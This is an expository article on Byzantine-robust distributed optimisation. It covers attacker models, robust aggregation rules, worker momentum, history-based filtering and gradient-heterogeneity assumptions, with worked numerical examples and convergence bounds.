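# Byzantine-robust optimisation when honest workers' gradients differ

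## Distributed training with faulty or malicious workers

Byzantine-robust optimisation is the study of how to train a machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may return wrong results, by accident or on purpose. Usually, a central server holds the model and workers hold the data. The workers compute how the model should change, the server combines their answers, and the process repeats many thousands of times. A Byzantine worker is one that may send the server any message. When the honest workers draw on the same data, their answers nearly agree and a very different answer is easy to notice, but when their data differ, their answers differ too, and a false answer can look like an honest one from an unusual dataset.

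The term "Byzantine" comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), by Lamport, Shostak and Pease, which concerns computer systems whose broken components give conflicting information to different parts of the system. The paper illustrates the problem with generals camped around an enemy city, who must agree on a plan by messenger although some of them may be traitors. Lamport first made the generals Albanian, but changed this after a colleague pointed out that it might offend Albanians living outside Albania.

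Hospitals train models this way, called federated learning, so that patient records can stay on site. *Using machine learning methods to investigate the impact of comorbidities* describes hospitals in Taiwan that each received the same initial model, computed updates on their own patients and sent those updates to a central server. *Real-world federated learning for brain imaging scientists* describes a much larger 2022 effort in which 71 institutions jointly improved a model that finds the boundaries of glioblastoma, a brain tumour.

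Strangers now also train language models together over the internet, in runs that anyone can join, including someone who wants to sabotage them. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, report a 72-billion-parameter model that unvetted participants trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments). *Agora* (2026) describes a smaller open run that trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model with 330 contributor nodes over 40 days.

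Even in a single company's data centre, where no worker need be malicious, chips can fail. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) studies hardware that returns wrong numbers without warning, and cites a report in which Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of training to this cause. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that some of these errors fade as training continues, while others bias later updates and do lasting damage, and that the error that looks largest at first is not necessarily the most harmful.

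### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, here written x. The loss is a single number that measures how badly the model fits some data. The gradient of the loss is the vector of its slopes, one for each parameter, and it points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. A small step the opposite way therefore lowers the loss. In the distributed version, with n workers of which f are Byzantine, round t runs as follows:

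1. The server sends the current model xₜ to all n workers.
2. Each honest worker draws a minibatch, a small random sample of its own data, computes the gradient of the loss on that sample and sends it back.
3. Each Byzantine worker sends whatever vector it likes.
4. The server turns the n received vectors v₁, …, vₙ into one vector by an aggregation rule A, and updates the model: xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ·A(v₁, …, vₙ), where γ is the step size.

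Ordinary training uses the plain average for A. Suppose there are four workers and the model has a single parameter, so each gradient is one number. The three honest workers send 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, which average to 1. To make the server move just as far in the wrong direction, the fourth worker sends −7, which makes the overall average (0.8 + 1.0 + 1.2 − 7)/4 = −1. Adding honest workers does not help. If 99 of them average 1, the hundredth worker can still bring the overall average to −1 by sending −199.

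Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that a single Byzantine worker can make a weighted sum of the workers' vectors equal any vector u, provided its own weight is not zero. To do this to the average of n workers' vectors, it sends n·u minus the sum of the other workers' vectors. No fixed choice of weights can therefore prevent the attack unless the server already knows which workers to exclude.

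In this example, the median would work much better than the average. The median of −7, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 is 0.9, close to the honest workers' average. Much of the field develops similar replacements for the average, which start to have difficulties when the false value is less obvious than −7.

### What the attacker may do and know

In the standard model, Byzantine workers may send arbitrary vectors. They know the aggregation rule, see what the honest workers send before choosing their own messages, and can coordinate. The server is reliable, and honest workers follow the protocol. If a worker sends nothing, the server in the model of Blanchard and colleagues treats the missing message as a vector of zeros. The server does not know which workers are Byzantine, but it is usually assumed to know an upper limit on how many there are.

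Byzantine workers can do more damage by coordinating. Suppose the server picks, from the vectors it received, the one with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. Blanchard and colleagues point out that this rule withstands one Byzantine worker but not two. With the same three honest values as before, let one Byzantine worker send −47 and a second send −11. The average of all five numbers is then −11. The average always has the smallest total squared distance to a set of points, so the server picks −11. The −47 is too far from the other values to be picked, but it moves the average to the second Byzantine worker's value.

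The attacker's one restriction is that the set of Byzantine workers stays the same throughout training. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) stress that this matters because a server can use a worker's past messages only if the worker keeps its identity. They suggest that registering all participants in advance would stop attackers from posing as someone else.

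The assumed attacker can read other workers' gradients, but a faulty chip or a hospital with mislabelled records does not. *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) defends this assumption in the usual way, by arguing that a method safe against the strongest attacker is also safe against weaker ones. That seems right, but the resulting guarantees describe the worst case, and a run affected only by accidents may do much better than the guarantees.

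### The honest loss

Without Byzantine workers the server would try to minimise the average loss over all n workers. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, note that this goal becomes vacuous once some workers are Byzantine. Their data may be corrupt, or they may have no data and simply invent their gradients, and there is no reason to want a model that fits such data. The goal therefore becomes to minimise the honest loss

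F(x) = (1/(n − f)) · Σ Fᵢ(x), with the sum running over the honest workers only,

where Fᵢ is the loss of worker i on its own data. The server never sees F directly, since it does not know whom to include in the sum.

The server does not know which workers are honest, and how much this matters depends on the data. Suppose that the loss of worker i is ½(x − aᵢ)², which is smallest at x = aᵢ. If all honest workers have the same data, say with aᵢ = 5, then the honest loss F is also smallest at 5, and the server could discard all but one of the honest workers without changing the answer. If three honest workers instead have a = 2, 5 and 11, F is smallest at the mean of these values, 6. A server that mistakes the third worker for an attacker and drops it gets 3.5, so when honest workers have different data, excluding one of them can cause an error even if nobody attacks.

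### Why honest gradients differ

Two random batches of records from the same hospital contain different patients, so their gradients differ slightly. This variation is called minibatch noise. If the gradient over all the hospital's records is 1.0, two batches might give 0.9 and 1.15. Averaging over a batch divides the typical deviation by the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large halves it, and using all the records removes it. The symbol σ² denotes a bound on the mean squared deviation. Averaging one worker's gradients over many rounds also reduces the noise, because deviations from different samples partly cancel.

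If one hospital treats mostly young adults and another treats mostly people over eighty, their gradients differ even when each hospital uses all its records. For example, one might have a full gradient of 1.0 and the other 3.0. This difference is called heterogeneity. A larger batch lets each hospital estimate its own full gradient more accurately, but it doesn't reduce the difference between the two.

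In experiments by Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*), larger batches easily fixed a failure that several robust aggregation rules suffer when gradients are noisy, provided the workers had identical data. When the data differed, for instance because each worker held different classes of images, larger batches did not bring the workers' gradients closer together, and a large drop in accuracy remained even with no attacker present.

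Such differences are common in practice. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* covers 22,234 people with HIV at six sites in five countries. Jointly trained models did substantially better than models trained at single sites, but how much a site gained depended on its size and on the differences between sites.

Malicious workers are harder to detect when honest workers' gradients differ. Suppose a third participant joins the two hospitals and keeps sending 5.0. It may be a clinic with sicker patients, or it may be lying. The server holds no patient records, so it cannot check the number, however much computing power it has.

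A server with suitable data of its own can also test the updates it receives. In the run that Lidin and colleagues describe, a validator measures whether a participant's update lowers the loss on small batches of text, and the system rescales the updates so that one abnormally large contribution cannot dominate. Participants in that run take 30 training steps between messages, whereas workers in the basic protocol send one gradient per message. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) exclude methods that score workers in this way because the server often has no clean dataset to score with. Most of the theory also assumes that the server sees only the vectors.

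### The vocabulary of the theorems

The theorems rely on assumptions about the shape of F. F is smooth with constant L if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved, ‖∇F(x) − ∇F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all x and y, which makes the effect of a short step predictable. A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. It may be the lowest point of F, a poor local minimum or a saddle.

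Strong convexity with constant μ rules out the bad cases by requiring F to curve upwards everywhere at least as much as the parabola (μ/2)‖x‖², which leaves exactly one minimum. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition, PL for short, asks for less:

‖∇F(x)‖² ≥ 2μ·(F(x) − F*), where F* is the lowest value of F.

Under PL, a small gradient guarantees a loss close to the minimum. Karimi, Nutini and Schmidt (2016), in *Linear Convergence of Gradient and Proximal-Gradient Methods Under the Polyak-Łojasiewicz Condition*, show that every strongly convex function satisfies PL with the same μ, and that some non-convex functions also satisfy it, such as x² + 3sin²(x) with μ = 1/32. They also note that typical deep neural networks have stationary points that are not optimal, which PL rules out. For such losses, the theorems guarantee only an approximate stationary point, where the gradient is small.

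### How to read a guarantee

A short calculation shows where the parts of a typical guarantee come from. Suppose that in round t the aggregation rule returns the true gradient of F plus an error eₜ. With step size 1/L, smoothness gives

F(xₜ₊₁) ≤ F(xₜ) − ‖∇F(xₜ)‖²/(2L) + ‖eₜ‖²/(2L).

The loss is sure to fall as long as the error is shorter than the gradient. Adding up T rounds and rearranging gives

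average of ‖∇F(xₜ)‖² ≤ 2L·(F(x₀) − F*)/T + average of ‖eₜ‖².

The term with T in the denominator depends on how bad the starting point is, and it shrinks to zero as T grows. The other term is the error floor, which further training cannot lower if Byzantine workers can cause an error of the same size in every round. Under the PL condition, the calculation bounds the loss itself. If every error has norm at most e, the gap F(x_T) − F* after T rounds is at most (1 − μ/L)ᵀ·(F(x₀) − F*) + e²/(2μ), so errors of the same size allow a larger gap when μ is small.

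Published theorems have this form with more detail in each term. For training with minibatches and a robust aggregation rule, Ruan and colleagues list a bound on the average squared gradient of the order of

(σ² + F(x₀) − F*)/√T + κ·(σ² + G²).

Here G² bounds the heterogeneity, and κ measures how far Byzantine workers can push the rule's output relative to the spread of the honest vectors. The formula omits constant factors. Running a hundred times as many rounds makes the first term ten times smaller but does not change the second.

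Every such guarantee also limits the Byzantine share δ = f/n, which must always be below one half. If five of ten workers send gradients that lead to a minimum at 2 and the other five send gradients that lead to a minimum at 11, the server cannot tell which group is honest. Many results require a smaller share, either because the aggregation rule is weak or because the honest workers' gradients differ too much.

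A floor in a theorem of this kind guarantees that the error will be no larger, but a better rule or a sharper proof might lower it. Only a lower bound can prove that an error of that size is unavoidable, usually by giving a problem on which every algorithm in some broad class has at least a stated error. Allouah and colleagues describe the guarantees that existed for heterogeneous data before their own work as extremely conservative and often at odds with experiments.

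## What can be guaranteed when all honest workers have the same data

Suppose every honest worker holds the same data and computes its gradient on all of it. All honest workers then send the same vector. If five workers send 1.7, 1.7, 1.7, −4 and −4, the server can take the value that more than half of them sent, and this is the correct gradient even though the two Byzantine workers agree with each other. This works for any Byzantine share δ below one half. The error is zero, so training goes exactly as it would without an attack.

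Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums*, use this case as a sanity check for aggregation rules. When the honest vectors are identical, a sound rule should return their common value, as a majority vote would. Having every honest worker compute the same gradient is wasteful, though, because extra workers make training safer but no faster. Workers can share the work by each computing on a different minibatch, but their gradients then contain noise.

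### Hiding a bias in the noise

Suppose 100 workers train a model with one parameter, and each honest minibatch gradient is −5 with probability 0.04 and 0 otherwise. This might happen if a rare kind of record had a large effect on the loss. The true gradient is the mean, −0.2, and the variance is 0.96. In a typical round without an attack, 96 workers send 0 and four send −5.

Suppose instead that every honest gradient is exactly 0 and that four Byzantine workers send −5. The server receives the same hundred numbers, but the true gradient is now 0, so every aggregation rule has an error of at least 0.1 in one of the two cases.

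"Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization" (Karimireddy et al., 2021) uses this construction to prove a limit on what any aggregation rule can achieve in a single round. With noise variance σ², a rare value of size σ/√p that occurs with probability p shifts the mean by σ√p. Byzantine workers can imitate such values as long as p is somewhat smaller than δ, the Byzantine share of workers, so they can cause an error of order σ√δ, or δσ² when squared. Adding workers doesn't reduce this error if δ stays the same.

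An error of 0.2 is small for one round, since a single honest gradient typically differs from the true one by about 1, but if it always has the same sign, it adds up to 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. The average of 100 honest gradients has a random error of about 0.1 per round, and because these errors partly cancel, they add up to only about 10 over the same number of rounds.

Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg designed an attack on this principle called "a little is enough". The Byzantine workers all send the honest mean shifted by the same number of standard deviations, which is small enough that some honest workers lie further out. With 25 workers of which 11 are Byzantine, the formula that Karimireddy and colleagues give for the attack yields a shift of about 1.06 standard deviations. About two of the 14 honest workers then lie beyond the Byzantine value. The sorted values are then 12 honest ones,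 the 11 Byzantine ones and the last two honest ones, so the median is Byzantine. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg tested several robust rules on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Under the attack, models trained with any of these rules were considerably less accurate than a model trained by plain averaging with no attacker.

### The limit for methods that ignore who sent what

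The same paper states this weakness as a theorem about permutation-invariant methods, whose result stays the same if someone reshuffles, within each round, which worker sent which vector. Medians, trimmed means and all other rules that use only the current round's vectors have this property. So does a method in which the server averages its own past updates, because those averages don't record which worker sent which vector.

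For every such method, Karimireddy and colleagues prove, there is a problem with a μ-strongly convex honest loss on which the expected error is at least of order

δσ²/μ.

The result holds even for strongly convex losses, which are normally easy to optimise. The error also grows without limit as μ shrinks, because a flatter loss has weaker gradients to counteract a bias that pushes the model away from the minimum.

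The proof extends the example above from one round to many. In the honest case, the loss is F(x) = ½μx² − 0.2x, which has its minimum at x = 0.2/μ. Each worker's gradient is μx − 5 with probability 0.04 and μx otherwise. In the attack case, the loss is F(x) = ½μx², which has its minimum at 0, and every honest gradient is exactly μx. In each round, the 24 Byzantine workers draw at random how many of them will send μx − 5, using the same probabilities as in the honest case.

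The server receives the same collection of numbers in both cases. If it ignores who sent them, it ends at the same x in both, and that x is at least 0.1/μ away from one of the two minima. In that case, the loss at x is at least 0.005/μ above its lowest value, which is at least 0.005 for μ = 1 and at least 0.5 for μ = 0.01.

The number of workers sending the rare value varies from round to round, so there are more Byzantine workers than the four senders they imitate in an average round. If more than 24 workers sent the rare value in the same round, the server could tell that some of them were honest. To rule this out, the theorem requires δn ≥ 4(1 + ln t) for a run of t rounds. With 24 Byzantine workers this covers only 148 rounds, and with 60 it covers about 1.2 million. Karimireddy and colleagues say that the error remains even after infinite time, which is slightly stronger than this condition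 supports for a fixed number of workers. However, the condition is very cautious, since in the example chance would produce more than 24 rare values in fewer than one round in a trillion.

Later papers sometimes cite the theorem loosely. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), which adapts an optimiser named Muon to Byzantine workers, presents it as a limitation under heterogeneous data, but in the theorem's proof all honest workers draw from one distribution. *Byzantine-Tolerant Methods for Distributed Variational Inequalities* (2023) states that the failure occurs even without heterogeneity. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* rightly adds that the result does not mean methods without memory fail on every problem.

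A server that keeps track of its workers can tell the two cases apart. In either case, it receives the rare value about 400 times over 100 rounds. In the honest case each of the 100 workers sends it about four times, while in the attack case the 24 Byzantine workers send it about 17 times each, if they share the task evenly, and the other 76 never send it. This works only because the same workers are Byzantine in every round.

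### Worker momentum

The server doesn't need to keep such records itself. Each worker can average its own gradients over time and send the average, known as its momentum. In the version that Karimireddy and colleagues analyse, only the honest workers' part of the basic round changes. After computing a minibatch gradient gᵢ, honest worker i updates its momentum,

mᵢ ← (1 − β)·gᵢ + β·mᵢ,

where β lies between 0 and 1, and sends mᵢ in place of gᵢ. In the first round it sets mᵢ = gᵢ. The server applies a robust aggregation rule to the momentums just as it would to gradients.

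With β = 0.9, the latest gradient has a weight of 10 per cent in the momentum, the one before it 9 per cent, the one before that 8.1 per cent, and so on. The momentum is roughly an average over the last 1/(1 − β) = 10 gradients. If the model's parameters did not change, the variance of the noise in an honest worker's momentum would settle at σ²(1 − β)/(1 + β). A constant shift in a worker's gradients would not shrink, because the weights add up to 1. The table gives the noise and the shift in the momentum when a worker shifts every gradient by σ.

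| β | Rounds averaged | Typical noise in an honest momentum | Shift divided by that noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00σ | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23σ | 4.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.07σ | 14 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.02σ | 45 |

A shift of one standard deviation would be undetectable in a single round. If a worker repeats the shift every round, momentum with β = 0.99 puts that worker 14 standard deviations away from the others.

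Of course, a Byzantine worker need not average anything. It can look at the honest momentums and send a vector that lies just inside their range. But that range is now much narrower. Karimireddy and colleagues show that in round t the mean squared distance between two honest momentums is at most

2σ²·((1 − β) + βᵗ⁻¹).

The second term comes from the first gradient and soon fades. If the aggregation rule's squared error is at most cδ times this distance, for some constant c, then the bias that Byzantine workers can cause falls from order σ√δ to order σ√(δ(1 − β)), which is a tenth as large for β = 0.99.

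The drawback of a β close to 1 is that the momentum relies more on old gradients, which were computed at earlier models. Farhadkhani and colleagues separate two effects of a larger β. It brings the honest momentums closer to one another, but it also takes their average further from the gradient at the current model. Small steps limit the second effect. Over 1/(1 − β) rounds the model moves by about γ‖m‖/(1 − β), where ‖m‖ is the length of a typical update, so by smoothness the gradient changes by at most L times that. Karimireddy and colleagues set 1 − β = 8Lγ, which limits the change to about an eighth of ‖m‖.

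The convergence rate follows from balancing progress against error. Leaving out constant factors and a contribution from the first few rounds, the average squared gradient over T rounds is at most

(F(x₀) − F*)/(γT) + Lγσ²·(1/n + δ).

The first term is large if the steps are too small to get anywhere. In the second, 1/n stands for the noise that remains in the average of the honest momentums, and δ stands for the Byzantine workers' bias. Both are multiplied by γ because 1 − β shrinks together with the step size. A step size proportional to 1/√T balances the two terms and gives a bound of order

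√(σ²·(1/n + δ)/T),

which goes to zero as T grows, even if δ stays fixed. The averaging window then grows in proportion to √T, so a run that is a hundred times longer averages over ten times as many rounds.

With no Byzantine workers, the formula becomes σ/√(nT), the usual rate for training on n workers. With 100 workers and a Byzantine share of 10 per cent, 1/n + δ is 0.11 instead of 0.01, so the same guarantee takes 11 times as many rounds. Adding workers at the same Byzantine share would reduce the number of rounds only slightly, since 1/n + δ can't fall below 0.10.

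The 2021 paper's proof for its own aggregation rule, centred clipping, requires a Byzantine share of at most about 10 per cent. Centred clipping shortens vectors that lie too far from the previous estimate, then averages them. Farhadkhani and colleagues object that choosing the cut-off requires knowing the noise variance in advance. They prove that momentum combined with any of six other rules, including the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, can reach any desired accuracy for every f < n/2. Their bounds are weaker in another respect, because they depend on the honest spread, measured as the largest distance between any two honest vectors. At a constant Byzantine share, the resulting bound gets worse as the number of workers grows, even for the best of the six rules.

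Their experiments support the combination. In the tests on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 5 of 15 workers were Byzantine, and in those on CIFAR-10, 5 of 25 were. With β = 0.99, the rules covered by the theorem reached about the same accuracy under four attacks as plain averaging did without any. With β = 0, the same rules did much worse under some attacks, including "a little is enough". Momentum alone was not enough, since a rule outside the theorem did equally badly on CIFAR-10 with and without it.

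The two groups got different results with centred clipping. It performed best in almost all of the 2021 experiments, but Farhadkhani and colleagues found that β = 0.99 helped it against one attack and badly hurt it against another, in which Byzantine workers train on wrong labels. The groups used different clipping cut-offs, which may explain part of the difference, since the right cut-off depends on how much noise remains in the momentum.

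*Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) describes worker momentum as the leading approach. In a faster version, each worker computes the gradient of the same minibatch at both the new and the previous model, and uses the difference to update its old average. This corrects for the staleness that otherwise forces the steps to be small. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the average squared gradient then falls like T^(−2/3) instead of T^(−1/2). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, that is a factor of 10,000 instead of 1,000. The faster version requires a second gradient computation in each round and a stronger assumption, that minibatch gradients, and not only the full gradient, change smoothly with the model.

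### Filtering by accumulated history

*Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li, 2018) removed the error floor for convex losses three years before the momentum result, by keeping the history on the server. Honest workers send ordinary minibatch gradients, and the server adds up everything each worker has sent. After T rounds, the honest workers' sums differ by an amount that grows like √T, because random errors partly cancel, while a constant bias shifts a worker's sum by an amount that grows like T. The server permanently removes any worker whose sum is too far from the others.

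A Byzantine worker can still evade this test by pushing one way early in training and the opposite way later, so that its sum looks normal. The damage need not cancel, because the model's parameters have changed in between. The server therefore keeps a second total for each worker, in which it multiplies each gradient by the model's displacement from its starting point. It also removes any worker whose gradient in the current round is implausibly far from the rest. Some Byzantine workers may pass all three tests throughout training, but the proof shows that their combined influence is too small to matter.

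For a smooth convex loss, the method reaches a loss within ε of the minimum after a number of rounds of order

1/ε + 1/(nε²) + δ²/ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors, for any Byzantine share below one half. Only the last term is due to the Byzantine workers.

Neural networks have non-convex losses. *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to these losses with an algorithm named SafeguardSGD. It adds up each worker's gradients over a shorter and a longer window, and removes workers whose sum over either window strays too far. It needs on the order of (1/n + δ²)/ε⁴ rounds to reach a gradient of length ε, while worker momentum needs (1/n + δ)/ε⁴. With 100 workers and δ = 0.1, the numerators are 0.02 and 0.11, so filtering appears to be five or six times faster. SafeguardSGD can also escape saddle points and find approximate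 local minima, which the theorems on worker momentum do not guarantee, although its bound for doing so grows with the number of parameters.

However, at least part of the apparent advantage of filtering comes from a stronger assumption about the noise. Both filtering papers assume that an honest gradient is always within a fixed distance of the true one, whereas the momentum theorem only requires finite variance. The stronger assumption excludes even Gaussian noise. It also means that Byzantine workers can't pass off very large values as rare honest ones. If honest vectors never exceed a length ρ, the server can shorten all longer vectors to ρ before averaging, and Karimireddy and colleagues point out that the squared error is then of order δ²ρ² instead of δρ².

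Karimireddy and colleagues also raise practical objections. Permanent removal is risky because the server may remove an honest worker by mistake. The SafeguardSGD experiments used different thresholds for different attacks, but a real attacker could switch attacks after the server had set its thresholds. SafeguardSGD also excludes a suspected worker only from the next round. In a test with 10 workers, four Byzantine workers behaved well until a chosen round and then sent enormous random vectors. The server removed them one round too late, and training never recovered. This last problem looks easy to fix, as Allen-Zhu and colleagues mention that a server can add a check for vectors far from the majority, and the 2018 algorithm already includes one.

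### Larger batches

The most direct remedy is to reduce the gradient noise by using larger batches. If each worker averages B samples per round, the variance falls from σ² to σ²/B, and the bias that Byzantine workers can hide in the noise falls from order σ√δ to order σ√(δ/B). For a method without memory, this lowers the error floor to about δσ²/(Bμ). Halving the floor therefore requires every worker to double its batch, and no finite batch removes it.

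For convex losses, Alistarh and colleagues calculate that reaching accuracy ε this way requires about 1/ε² samples per worker per round for at least 1/ε rounds, or 1/ε³ per worker in total. Their own method needs on the order of 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, their method reduces the number of gradients each worker computes from a million to ten thousand.

Batch size still matters when workers use momentum. *On the Optimal Batch Size for Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yang, Shi and Li, 2023) fixes the total number of gradients that honest workers may compute, so doubling the batch size halves the number of updates. It then finds the batch size that minimises the convergence bound for worker momentum. According to its formula, the best batch size grows with the share of Byzantine workers and, when there are many workers, nearly triples as that share rises from 10 to 40 per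 cent. The best batch size also grows with the cube root of the total number of gradients, so it doubles when that total is eight times as large.

In their experiments, very large batches reduced accuracy even without an attack, as also happens in ordinary training. To remedy this, they divide the aggregated momentum by its length, so that its size no longer affects how far the model moves. This did about as well as existing methods when faulty workers sent gradients with flipped signs, and better against carefully designed attacks.

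### The price of a constant Byzantine share

Even the best of these methods needs more rounds when some workers are Byzantine, and some of the extra rounds are unavoidable. Alistarh and colleagues prove that for convex losses every algorithm needs at least on the order of 1/(nε²) + δ²/ε² samples per worker, whereas one honest worker training alone would need about 1/ε². If the Byzantine share δ is 10 per cent, then no number of workers can be more than about 100 times faster than a single worker, and adding workers beyond roughly 100 brings little further speedup.

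Byzantine workers slow training, but they do not limit its final accuracy if honest workers have the same data and the Byzantine workers stay the same. Under these conditions, a long enough run brings the guaranteed error below any target, whether the Byzantine share is 1 or 40 per cent. This result is the benchmark for the harder problem in which the data differ. Averaging over time can remove the noise term σ² from an error floor of the form κ·(σ² + G²), but it leaves the heterogeneity term G², because each worker's average converges to that worker's own gradient.

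## Assumptions about how far honest gradients may differ

If honest workers' data may differ without limit, no algorithm can guarantee a useful model, even when the gradients contain no noise and few workers are Byzantine. Consider ten workers, two of them Byzantine. Workers 1 and 2 send x − z, the gradient of the loss ½(x − z)², and the other eight send x, the gradient of ½x². If workers 1 and 2 are Byzantine, the honest workers' average loss is smallest at 0. The same messages would arrive if workers 9 and 10 were Byzantine and copied workers 3 to 8, but the average loss of the honest workers, now 1 to 8, would be smallest at z/4.

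The server receives the same messages either way, so it returns the same model, and that model lies at least z/8 from one of the two minima. This distance is at least 1 when z = 8 and at least 1,000 when z = 8,000. A limit on how far honest gradients may differ rules out the larger values of z. If workers 1 to 8 are honest, the mean squared deviation of their gradients from their average is 3z²/16, so a theorem that assumes this quantity never exceeds 12 applies only when z is at most 8.

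Data and Diggavi (2021), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional SGD with Local Iterations on Heterogeneous Data*, argue that two other ways of relating honest gradients do not suit federated learning, where each participant has its own records. One is to assume that all workers draw on the same data. The other is to store data redundantly across workers so that the server can detect false answers.

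### Separate bounds for noise and heterogeneity

The noise bound compares a worker's minibatch gradient gᵢ with the same worker's full gradient. For every honest worker i and every model x,

E‖gᵢ(x) − ∇Fᵢ(x)‖² ≤ σ²,

where E is the average over random minibatches. Heterogeneity conditions compare the full gradients of different workers. Since a minibatch gradient is correct on average, the two kinds of deviation simply add up. If one worker's minibatch gradients have a variance of 2 and the workers' full gradients have a variance of 5, the minibatch gradients have a mean squared distance of 7 from the honest average.

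Heterogeneity in this sense includes some sampling error. Two hospitals that draw patients from the same population still have different patients on file, so their full gradients differ a little. Data and Diggavi show that, when gradients rarely take extreme values, a worker's full gradient differs from the average by at most the sum of two amounts. The first is fixed and comes from differences between populations. The second comes from sampling error and is of order √(d/m), ignoring logarithmic factors, where d is the number of parameters and m is the number of records per worker. Collecting four times as many records halves the second amount.

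Some papers bound the length of every gradient instead of assuming a heterogeneity condition. *Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the loss on any single record changes by at most C times the distance the model parameters move, so no gradient is longer than C. The mean squared deviation is then at most C², and it equals C² if half the honest workers have the gradient C and the other half −C. However, C is just as large when all workers have identical data. Data and Diggavi object to bounded-gradient assumptions for this reason, saying that the resulting guarantees hide the effect of heterogeneity.

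### A uniform bound

The simplest heterogeneity condition uses one constant for all models:

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Fᵢ(x) − ∇F(x)‖² ≤ G² for every x, with the sum running over the honest workers.

Data and Diggavi use a stricter version, in which every single honest worker must stay within the bound.

The condition suits losses that have the same curvature but different minima. In the earlier example with minima at 2, 5 and 11, the gradients are x − 2, x − 5 and x − 11. They differ by the same amounts at every x, so the condition holds everywhere with G² = 14.

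When the curvature differs between workers, the condition can fail even for very simple problems. Allouah and colleagues give an example from least-squares regression. The model has a single parameter x and predicts x·u for an input u, and its loss on a record with target y is ½(xu − y)². Worker 1 holds one record, with u = 1 and y = 0, and worker 2 holds another, with u = 0 and y = 1. Their losses are ½x² and ½, so their gradients are x and 0. The average gradient is x/2, and each worker's gradient differs from it by x/2, so the variance is x²/4. This grows without limit as x grows, so no constant G² is large enough for every x.

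Training may never go near x = 1,000. If the model stays between −R and R, G² = R²/4 is enough. But a proof would have to show that Byzantine workers can't push the model out of this range, and the error floor would grow with R².

### A bound that grows with the gradient

(G, B)-dissimilarity adds a term that depends on the average gradient:

(1/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Fᵢ(x) − ∇F(x)‖² ≤ G² + B²·‖∇F(x)‖² for every x.

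The uniform bound is the special case B = 0. The two-worker regression satisfies the new condition with G = 0 and B = 1, because the variance of its gradients, x²/4, equals the square of their average. Ruan and colleagues adopt the condition for minibatch training, partly because the uniform bound fails for least squares.

The condition allows honest workers' gradients to differ widely far from a minimum, where the average gradient is large. At the minimum, the average gradient is zero, so the bound on their variance is G². The condition still excludes problems in which the workers' gradients grow while cancelling one another. If one worker has the loss ½x² and another has −½x², their gradients x and −x average to zero everywhere, but their variance is x², which no choice of G and B can bound for all x.

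A large B allows honest gradients to differ from their average by much more than the average's own length. Suppose ten workers have gradients of equal length at right angles to one another, as might roughly happen if each worker held a different kind of data. The average is then much shorter than each gradient, and the variance is nine times the average's squared length. If G = 0, B² must therefore be at least 9. A false gradient pointing in a very different direction from the average would not look unusual among these gradients. A large B therefore reduces the share of Byzantine workers that any method can tolerate, which must be below 1/(2 + B²).

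### What determines G and B

The condition itself doesn't explain where the two constants come from, a gap that *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) addresses for regression. For a broader class of convex problems, Allouah and colleagues prove a formula. Suppose every honest loss Fᵢ is convex and smooth with constant Lᵢ, and the honest loss F is smooth and satisfies the PL condition with constant μ. Let x* be the minimiser of F and L_max the largest of the Lᵢ. Then (G, B)-dissimilarity holds with

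G² = (2/(n − f)) · Σ ‖∇Fᵢ(x*)‖² and B² = 2L_max/μ − 1.

The proof has four steps:

1. The variance of the honest gradients equals their mean squared length minus the squared length of their average.
2. Each gradient ∇Fᵢ(x) is the sum of its value at x* and its change between x* and x. The squared length of a sum is at most twice the sum of the squared lengths, which explains the factor 2 in G².
3. Because each loss is convex and smooth, the mean squared change is at most 2L_max·(F(x) − F*). This step also uses the fact that the honest gradients cancel at x*.
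4. The PL condition gives F(x) − F* ≤ ‖∇F(x)‖²/(2μ), so the mean squared change is at most (L_max/μ)·‖∇F(x)‖². Doubling this as in step 2 and subtracting the squared average from step 1 gives B².

No valid G² can be less than half of this value, because the term with B is zero at x* and G² must therefore be at least the whole variance there. The formula for B² can be much further from the best value. In the two-worker regression, L_max = 1 and μ = ½, so the formula gives B² = 3 although B² = 1 is enough.

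A fuller example has three honest workers with losses ½x², ½(x − 6)² and 2(x − 3)². Their gradients are x, x − 6 and 4(x − 3), and their average is 2(x − 3), so the honest loss is smallest at x = 3. The three gradients there are 3, −3 and 0, with a mean square of 6. At a distance s from the minimum, the variance is 6 + 2s² and the squared average gradient is 4s², so the smallest valid constants are G² = 6 and B² = 0.5. With L_max = 4 and μ = 2, the formula gives G² = 12 and B² = 3. The table compares several valid bounds for this problem.

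| Method | G² | B² | Bound on the variance at s = 10 (true value 206) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | 6 | 0.5 | 206 |
| Formula with L_max and μ | 12 | 3 | 1,212 |
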